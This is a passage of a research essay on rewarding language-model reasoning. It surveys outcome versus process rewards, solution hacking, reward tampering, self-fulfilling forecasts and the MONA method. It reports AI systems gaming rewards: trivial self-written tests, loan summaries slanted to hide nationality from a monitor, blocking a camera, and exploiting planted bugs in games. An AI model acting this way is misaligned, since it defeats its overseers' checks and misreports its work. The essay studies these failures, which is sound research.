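The two versions got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on outcomes made more mistakes in the steps leading to its answers. The second column is noisy because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the figures are 7.9% for the outcome-trained version and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

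Some of the mistakes are also more like errors in English than in mathematics. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days. The model correctly works out that he uses six a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies by two to get twelve. This version had seen no examples of how people write out such solutions except the five in its prompt, and its reward did not depend on whether its sentences made sense.

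Another of their results makes the contrast less sharp. The researchers trained a separate model to predict, from the working so far, whether the final answer would be right. They gave it only the correctness of answers to learn from. Yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with the correctness of the answers only 77% of the time. When they used its predictions as the reward, mistakes in the working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (The predictor also helped choose the final solutions in both cases, which is why the first figure isn't 19.8%.)

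Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the predictor than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, so rewarding right answers indirectly encourages sound steps to some extent. If the outcome is a user's satisfaction rating, manipulating the user may raise it, and rewarding the rating would then encourage manipulation.

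### Working that the answer doesn't need

A human rater can judge whether a model's working is correct, but not whether the model used it. Yu and colleagues measure two properties that useful working should have.

The *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) shows whether the model needed its own working. The researchers cut the working off after *k* tokens (words or pieces of words) and make the model answer at once. Let *p*(*k*) be the probability that it then gives its original answer, and *p*(*T*) the probability with all *T* tokens in place. Then

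CIR = (1/*T*) · Σ JS(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*)), summed over *k* from 1 to *T*.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are those of two coins that land heads with probabilities *p*(*k*) and *p*(*T*), and the divergence is 0 when they are the same. A CIR near 0 therefore means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any working.

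The *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone else could use the working. The researchers delete the answer from the working and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which tries to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because working with missing steps can still pass.

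The 40 training tasks came from a collection called ReasoningGym and included algebra, logic puzzles and rotating a grid of numbers. Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on them with RLVR generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. In one extreme case, a Llama model of similar size learned to answer a number puzzle by writing the placeholder text from its instructions, "reasoning process here", as its working.

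The outcome reward may not have weakened the capacity, though it looks that way. The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, without any working. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well this way, averaging about 5 percentage points better. On the remaining tasks, training with working did better by 18 points. So the model mostly hadn't needed the working where it decayed. It may well have been using some capacity for rotating grids inside the network, which neither measure would detect.

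RLVR could improve the model's reasoning steps when the model needed them to reach the answer. CIR and SR both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy went up by more than 50 points, but SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is roughly what we would expect from the task-advantage ratio, since training favours good steps when the answer depends on them.

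Even then, the working can be wrong. Yu and colleagues give one of the improved MATH solutions, which finds the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle happens to have the same area, so the model's answer is marked correct.

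Yu and colleagues found two fixes. One is to show the model good working before RLVR starts. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if for a student. They trained the small model to imitate the working but not the answers, then ran RLVR as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of RLVR.

| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
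|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So the outcome reward could maintain and even strengthen good working once the model had some. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' point about starting models.

The other repair is a joint reward, either *r* + α · SR or *r* + β · CIR, where *r* is the usual reward for the answer and α and β are weights. With a weight of 1, each version raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same as under ordinary RLVR. A model could game the SR reward by copying the question into its working, so that GPT-4o mini would no longer need to be shown the question. However, the gains remained under a stricter version of SR that strips out paraphrases of the question.

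Because the two parts of this reward are added together, a wrong answer with sufficient working earns as much as a right answer with useless working. In one solution, a model trained on the SR reward worked out that two ways of rearranging a string of digits each took ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two numbers were the same. The extra reward also did little to improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do.

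These were small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and at most 1,024 tokens of written reasoning. Leading models write much longer solutions to much harder problems and presumably need more of what they write, so the share of useless reasoning could be quite different for them.

Neither measure would detect the kind of failure where a model tries whole numbers in writing, because its answer also depends on what it wrote and anyone can follow the writing.

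### Skipping the part that matters

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) directly studies this failure, which it calls *solution hacking*. Its opening example is a model that solves a quadratic by trying numbers. For a problem *q*, let *C*(*q*) be the capability the problem targets, and *M*(*q*) the set of methods that experts accept as exercising it. A solution is a hack if it reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces *C*(*q*) with a shortcut outside *M*(*q*).

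On this definition, the same technique can be fine in one problem and a hack in another. Trying candidate roots is fine if it's an accepted method for the problem and the search covers every possibility. In one chemistry example, a model asked to identify a thallium salt recalls thallium sulfate and confirms that it has the right proportion of metal, 81%. It hasn't ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), because it never works out their figures. In a clean solution to a similar problem, the model derives an equation from the data before proposing iron, then uses the equation to exclude the alternatives.

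Their main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tests the odd numbers nearby to see which are prime, and multiplies runs of six until one matches. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a numerical search replaces the intended derivation. But every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves both that the answer is right and that there is no other. It's hard to see what the intended derivation would have added. Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on what goes into *M*(*q*), and reasonable people can disagree about that.

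To find out how common hacks are, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts classed 35.2% as hacks. That isn't an estimate of the general rate, because the researchers had deliberately stocked the sample with suspicious solutions. They used the labels to calibrate an automatic judge, a vote among language models, which agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. The judge then classed as hacks:

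- 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems,
- 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems, and
- 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists.

The last two figures pool eleven models, including some weak ones. With only the strongest version from each family, they drop to 16.1% and 26.3%.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed 39% of the hacks the experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. This holds only if more than about 30% of solutions were hacks, since below that level false alarms would outnumber misses. The increase with difficulty is therefore easier to trust than the individual rates.

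Checking for errors is a poor way to tell hacks from honest solutions, because a solution can bypass the capacity by searching for the answer without making any errors, and a real derivation can contain a mistake. When the researchers tried an automatic checker that looks for incorrect steps, only about 42% of the right answers it flagged were hacks. It also flagged 53% of the honest solutions, usually for small slips.

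Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to take shortcuts, to test whether the models couldn't do the derivations or could but didn't. The strictest instruction required the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if it had guessed any of them. The table shows results on about a thousand attempts at hard problems.

| | Ordinary instruction | Strictest instruction |
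|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Right answers without a hack | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Hacked solutions, right or wrong | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Gave up | 0% | 22.5% |

If the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing, the share of right answers without a hack should have gone up, but it went down slightly. On these problems, the models seem mostly to have used shortcuts where they couldn't derive the answer, although the instruction also made them give up on some problems they could have solved. On olympiad-level mathematics, by contrast, an instruction to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised the share of right answers without a hack from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had some capacity there that they weren't using.

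Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR teaches models to do this. If only the final answer counts, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a derived answer earns no more than a guessed one. The conjecture is reasonable given how the reward works, but they compared finished models and didn't train any, and they don't claim to have shown it.

The trend across versions does not settle the question either. The hack rate fell over three versions of OpenAI's GPT models, from 49.5% to 37.0%, and over three versions of Google's Gemini, from 20.7% to 13.4%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the fourth. Developers changed many things between versions, and a more capable model has less need to guess. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without a penalty for shortcuts and compare the results.

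### Right once, or right every time

A model that has a capacity should be able to solve the same kind of problem repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, all based on questions that at least one leading model had got wrong.

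Each model answers every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, its single-try accuracy on that question is *c*/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is *c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3)/360. Multiplying this chance across the four variants gives the probability that all sixteen answers are right.

The best five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If mistakes were spread evenly at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen right answers in a row only 61% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on questions about visual perception. A high average can evidently hide a patchy capacity, but Kelly and colleagues didn't study training, so their results are no evidence that RLVR caused the patchiness.

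Their measure could sharpen an outcome reward if the model were rewarded only for getting a whole family right. Suppose a family contains four quadratics, one of which has awkward roots. Deriving the roots gets all four right 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while trying whole numbers does so only 4% of the time (0.95³ × 0.05). But if all four have whole-number roots, trying whole numbers succeeds 81% of the time against 66% for deriving, a bigger lead than it had on single equations. Rewarding consistency would therefore help only if the shortcut failed on some of the variants. Kelly and colleagues make their variants with changes such as renaming things and reordering clauses, and reordering an equation's terms doesn't change its roots.

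## What happens when the agent can change the outcome or its measurement?

A model that solves an equation by trying whole numbers skips the algebra its designer wanted it to do, but it doesn't change the equation or the answer key. An agent that can edit files, spend money or send messages may be able to change the outcome or how it is measured. A coding agent rewarded for the share of tests its program passes can rewrite the tests. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can bring about the event it predicted. A research assistant rewarded when readers reach the right conclusion can make up the evidence that convinces them.

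Only the rewritten tests give a false reading. The forecaster was right, and the readers may believe the truth, so measuring the outcome more carefully wouldn't help in either case.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the reward as the output of a process that the agent may be able to influence. At each time *t*, a program with settings Θₜ turns the state of the world, *S*ₜ, into a reward, *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ). The designer wanted *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* stands for the settings that match the intended task.

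*Reward function tampering* means influencing the program that computes the reward, or its settings, in a way the designer had assumed wouldn't happen, such as by rewriting the tests. In *RF-input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone and feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. By these definitions, the boat that circled a lagoon for points wasn't tampering, because it neither changed the scoring rules nor fed them false information.

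Their running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. The reward is

Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

where each setting is either +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects them. But the settings also have squares of their own on the grid, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its square. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will turn both settings to +1 and collect everything.

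Everitt and colleagues use a general method to find such incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent can have a reason to change the settings only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the settings, to its reward. Even if there is such a chain, the agent may have no reason to change them.

One way to break the chain is to have the agent judge its plans by its current settings, so that flipping a setting gains it nothing directly. But if the agent knows its future self will follow the new settings, it has a reason to keep the old ones. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The approach works if the agent instead plans as if its future self would keep the current settings, even though this may be false. It then doesn't avoid the user, who corrects its settings, and it collects diamonds.

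*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how current language models behave when they can change the outcome or its measurement. In the study, 12 models played text games with access to a file system that contained planted exploits. On average, the models exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8% of runs and read a hidden solution in 12.7%. In two-player games, they could also write to a file that fed text to their opponent, which is closer to tampering because it interferes with the contest itself. They did so in 3.8% of runs. Seven of the 12 models never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 31.4% of runs.

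In a separate test on five of the models, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Harder games mostly led to more hacking, much as harder problems led to more shortcuts in mathematics. Roth and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so their figures don't show what kind of reward produced the hacking.

### Making the forecast come true

Suppose a designer scores a forecaster by squared error. The forecaster announces a probability *q* for some event, and its loss is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected loss is

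*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

This rule is popular because it encourages honesty. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only if the forecaster announces the true probability. The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), measures the event's unpredictability, and a forecaster who can only forecast cannot reduce it. For an event with probability 0.7, the lowest expected loss such a forecaster can achieve is 0.21.

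An agent that can also act can remove the unpredictability. If it forces the event to happen and predicts it with certainty, its loss is 0. Preventing the event and predicting that it won't happen also gives a loss of 0, so the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes as long as it determines which one occurs. Forcing the event is worthwhile if the downside to the agent is less than 0.21 on the same scale. Raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 can also be worthwhile, since it cuts the loss from 0.21 to 0.09.

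The forecast in this case is accurate because the agent is good at controlling events, but the designer wanted to reward it for being good at predicting them.

An agent may be able to change an outcome just by forecasting it. Machine-learning researchers call such a forecast *performative*. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability *q* that a bank will fail, and worried depositors make the true probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 50%, and its expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 100%, the bank fails with probability 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.20. Announcing 0% also gives an expected loss of 0.20. The expected loss for any announcement is 0.20 + 0.20*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.5, so the one correct forecast gets the worst possible score.

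### Emily and the children

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a believer in a similar position. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of them will come out with probability 1 minus half her confidence that there is a child on the grass, so the probability is 1/2 if she is certain that there is and 1 if she is certain that there isn't.

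We can score Emily's eleven beliefs by squared error. If she believes what she sees, her error on that belief is 0, but the best she can do for each of the ten children in the summerhouse is to say 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. If she becomes certain that the grass is empty, her error is 1 on that belief and 0 on the other ten, for a total of 1. So she is more accurate overall if she denies the existence of the child she is looking at.

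Most people think this would be irrational, even if accuracy is the whole point of belief. Greaves developed a decision theory for beliefs that gives sensible answers to most puzzles of this sort, but not to this one. Berker (2013) objects more broadly to theories that derive what we ought to believe from the value of having true beliefs. He argues that, like the corresponding theories in ethics, they justify implausible trade-offs.

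One defence is to hold the world fixed when comparing beliefs. If the child is there and what the other ten will do is already settled, denying that the child is there can only make Emily less accurate. This view gives a belief no credit for accuracy it gains by changing the world. I think that's right about Emily, but it doesn't help a designer much, because reinforcement learning rewards a better score equally whether the agent got it by learning about the world or by changing it.

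### Lying for the truth

Bright (2016) argues in *On Fraud* that a sincere wish to see the truth accepted can be a reason for scientists to cheat. His argument challenges the common view that ambition is to blame for scientific fraud, and the hope that scientists who cared more about truth and less about credit would cheat less.

In Bright's model, several scholars investigate a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each runs an experiment that points to an answer, which may be wrong, and then publishes an answer. The community adopts whichever answer wins a vote among the publications. Fraud means publishing something other than what the experiment showed. *Credit seekers* want the community to adopt the answer they published, while *truth seekers* want it to adopt the true answer.

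Suppose, with invented numbers, that three scholars' publications count as votes between two possible answers, J and K. One scholar has good background reasons to be 90% confident in J. Experiments on the question are right 70% of the time, and hers points to K. By Bayes' theorem, that should raise her confidence in K from 10% to about 21%. She expects her two colleagues to publish honestly and to disagree with each other, so their votes cancel out and her publication decides the result.

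If she's a truth seeker, she should publish J, which gives the community a 79% chance of ending up with the truth, compared with 21% if she reports her actual result. A credit seeker in her place would win the vote with either answer, so even a small risk of getting caught would deter a lie.

Whether her fraud harms the community depends on whether the scholars' initial confidence is well founded. If all three start out 90% confident in J and reason as she does, they will all publish J regardless of what they find. If their confidence is well founded, the community is right 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a vote among three honest reports. If it's a shared prejudice, experiments can't correct it, because nobody publishes the results that count against it.

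The argument depends on scholars distrusting their own experiments. Bright shows that if they are nearly certain of their results, motivating them to seek the truth may reduce fraud after all. But a capable AI model will often have background knowledge that outweighs a single result. A designer who rewards the model for the truth of what its readers end up believing gives it the same motive, and it will earn less reward for an honest report whenever a false one would better persuade readers of the truth.

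*Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science* presents a mathematical model in which high status makes it easier to gain more, so questionable research practices can be worthwhile over a career even when they aren't for any single publication. Scholars who seek credit therefore have a reason to cheat that they wouldn't have if they cared only about the current paper.

### Judging an action before its results

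That suggests a general remedy, which is to reward an action for how good it looks in advance and never for its results. The agent then gets no extra reward if rigging an event or inventing evidence works.

In 2022, Ought, a research organization that developed AI tools for reasoning, proposed breaking long tasks into short steps that people can understand, and judging each step by whether it's the right thing to do. When someone reviews the medical literature to decide whether iron supplements would help, we trust the conclusion because of how they searched for and weighed the studies. The argument is partly practical, because results are slow or expensive to collect for many of the questions that matter most, such as which long-term policy to adopt.

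A system trained on outcomes will eventually raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that's easier than doing the task. People may be able to avoid this if they understand the role of each component and have trained it only to fill that role.

Ought recognized that competition would push developers to train on outcomes instead. Training a whole system on its final result usually improves the score, but if the system was built from meaningful steps, those steps gradually lose their original meaning. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones.

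Rewarding each step isn't enough on its own either, because ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an early step credit for later rewards. An agent trained that way has an incentive to find steps that both look good to the judge and set up a high reward later, including by tampering.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximizes the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA favours the action that maximizes

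*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In practice, the researchers let the agent attempt the whole task, cut the attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete task. Any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's foresight, and the overseer must not wait to see how things turn out.

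If the forecaster first chooses whether to rig the event and then makes its forecast, ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the rigging with the 0.21 it saves. Under MONA, the reward for rigging depends only on the overseer's judgment of it, and the forecaster then does best by forecasting honestly, given whether it rigged the event. The bank forecast is harder to handle because a single action both states the probability and changes it. MONA would help there only if the overseer judged the forecast on the evidence instead of scoring it against what happened to the bank.

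### Trivial tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each of the two language-model environments, both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in how they credited steps for later rewards.

The programming environment comes close to the coding agent that rewrites its tests. A model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.)

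After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests that were correct but useless. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good tests.

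In the loan environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from that summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that referred to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Each decision earned 1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

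The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, then base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

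The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses a box to block the camera's view, then pushes in both boxes for twice the reward. With MONA and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box without blocking the camera.

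An experiment with the loans shows why the approval mustn't depend on results. The researchers had a separate, frozen model read the agent's summary and make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would discriminate on its behalf.

### How far the overseer can see

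A MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because recognizing a good move is often easier than finding one. If the approval instead accurately reflected how well the best possible play would do after each action, the agent would play perfectly.

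The overseer's foresight limits the agent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. An overseer judging that move in advance would presumably have marked it down. This matters little in Go, where winning is exactly what the designer wants and can safely be rewarded. In medicine or engineering, relying on the overseer's foresight could mean missing a treatment or design that works for reasons nobody yet understands. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still too small to justify its drawbacks.

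The overseer can also be wrong about a single step. MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a bad action sound promising. In the programming environment, the agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected output. An overseer who asks for outside help may do no better. If traders in a prediction market noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

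Approval is in effect an exercise reward, since it rewards actions that look well judged, whatever their outcomes. It therefore has the same weakness as the grader who couldn't tell a real derivation from a fake one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but this may severely restrict an agent that can do a lot of damage in one step.

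Their approval in Camera Dropbox came from a computed solution to the intended task, which designers don't usually have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that solution with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The table compares the best run with the original results.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
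|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, computed approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might learn either to push one box in or to block the camera.

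## Can the steps of reasoning be rewarded instead of the answer, or along with it?

MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step before anyone knows how it turns out. People can't read every step of a training run that produces millions of solutions, so developers train a second language model to judge them. When the steps are lines of written reasoning, this model is called a *process reward model*. It reads the question and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) contrasts it with an *outcome reward model*, which reads a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right.

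If rewarding the steps works, it provides a grader that can tell a real derivation from a fake one, which the quadratic example lacked. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from mathematics.

### From a solution to a score

The builder has to decide what counts as a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. Other researchers split at blank lines, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to decide where to split.

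The judge then needs labelled examples. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step as positive (correct and making progress), neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative, and stop at the first negative one. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the judge, so the judge had misjudged at least one step in each.

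Human labels are expensive, so many developers use sampled continuations instead. In the method *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. The label measures how often the model succeeds from that step, not whether the step is correct. A false line gets 0.7 if the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in seven continuations out of ten, while a true line in a very hard problem might get 0.1. In the quadratic example, opening by trying whole numbers would get 0.95 and opening with algebra 0.90, so the step scores would favor the shortcut, just as the outcome reward does.

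Still, a judge can learn a good deal about steps from answers alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes small judges that reason in writing about a solution before scoring it. One was trained on just 3,200 solutions, labelled only by their outcomes, and scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the errors that people have marked in solutions. A version built on a model that reasons at greater length scored 85.2, ahead of a specialized judge 18 times its size. The researchers say the method works because the steps in mathematics largely determine the outcome, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

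Finally, the step scores have to become one number. Suppose a model solves x² − 5x + 5 = 0 in five steps, and a judge gives each step the probability in brackets, taking the earlier steps as given. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The coefficients are 1, −5 and 5. (0.99)
2. The discriminant is 25 − 20 = 5. (0.98)
3. The square root of 5 is 2.5. (0.20)
4. So x is (5 + 2.5)/2 or (5 − 2.5)/2. (0.95)
5. The roots are 3.75 and 1.25. (0.95)

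The table compares this solution with three others.

| Solution | Last step | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five steps above | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4.07 |
| Five sound steps, each scored 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| The same solution in ten steps, each scored 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 9.00 |
| One empty sentence, scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Using only the last step's score makes the faulty solution look better than the sound one, because the mistake is in the middle. That rule makes more sense when the scores estimate the chance of eventual success, since they should then drop at step 3 and stay low. The minimum and the product both reflect the mistake. The product can be read as the probability that every step is right, but it also penalizes a solution for being split into more steps.

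Adding up the scores has the opposite bias. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more and more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that could be wrong. When the researchers instead compared each solution with a per-step average, solutions with many steps were at a disadvantage, and the model ended up writing a single very long step.

The empty sentence does best under every rule except the sum. It is a fair example even though nobody would mistake it for a solution, because a judge of steps isn't necessarily checking for one.

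### Choosing among 1,860 attempts

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH set, picked the solution to each problem that the judge scored highest, and checked its final answer. They didn't train a model to raise its step scores. The picks were right 78.2% of the time with the product rule and 77.6% with the minimum, so the choice of rule hardly mattered here.

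They also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, published too late to be in the model's training data. The process reward model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The lead over the outcome reward model was 18 points in calculus but only 4 in competition mathematics.

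The two judges had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't clean. The researchers then used their large process reward model to label data for smaller judges, which all learned from the same solutions. Step labels again worked best. Labelling a whole solution as good only if every step was sound worked less well, and labelling it by its final answer worked worst. So part of the advantage came from not rewarding right answers with bad working, and part came from showing the judge where the mistake was.

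OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this result as good for safety. Rewarding steps trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, and here it also seemed to improve performance, so developers would have no reason to avoid it. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. Even within mathematics, the result may not carry over to training. A reward model may pick well among solutions from a model that wasn't trained on its scores, but pick badly once training favours whatever it scores highly.

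A step can be correct without exercising the intended capacity. In one of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues reproduce, the model needs a square root of 2 in arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers wrap around after 22. It tries 3, which fails, and then 5, which works. The judge rightly approves every step, since each is true. By the same standard, "try x = 1, which gives 2, so it isn't a root" is a good step in solving a quadratic. A process reward model could therefore give no reward for faked steps and still give full reward for trying whole numbers.

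### DeepSeek's decision

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without scoring its individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts, although DeepSeek did not reward these changes directly.

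The team gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether the models score answers or steps. In large-scale training, the policy tends to find ways to exploit the reward models, and retraining them in response takes a lot of computing power and complicates the rest of the training process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, adds that the team had tried process reward models early on and found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

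The DeepSeek team also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, so it didn't want to reward the model for following them. As a result, the model's reasoning was hard for people to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the team added a small reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but the answers slightly worse.

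DeepSeek still used learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking.

### High marks for wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They studied two families of publicly available process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's scores estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the last step's score. Qwen's scores are meant to locate the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step.

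The researchers first edited existing solutions. Changes in wording and length had little effect on either judge's scores, as should be the case. The judges were less reliable when the logic changed. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question, which left the solution with no problem to solve, lowered Qwen's score by 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20. An automated search also found strings of text that raised the scores of flawed solutions, though it worked much better on the smallest judge than on the larger ones.

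In the main experiment, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on AIME problems, with a judge's scores for its reasoning steps as the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, a result the two runs reached in opposite ways.

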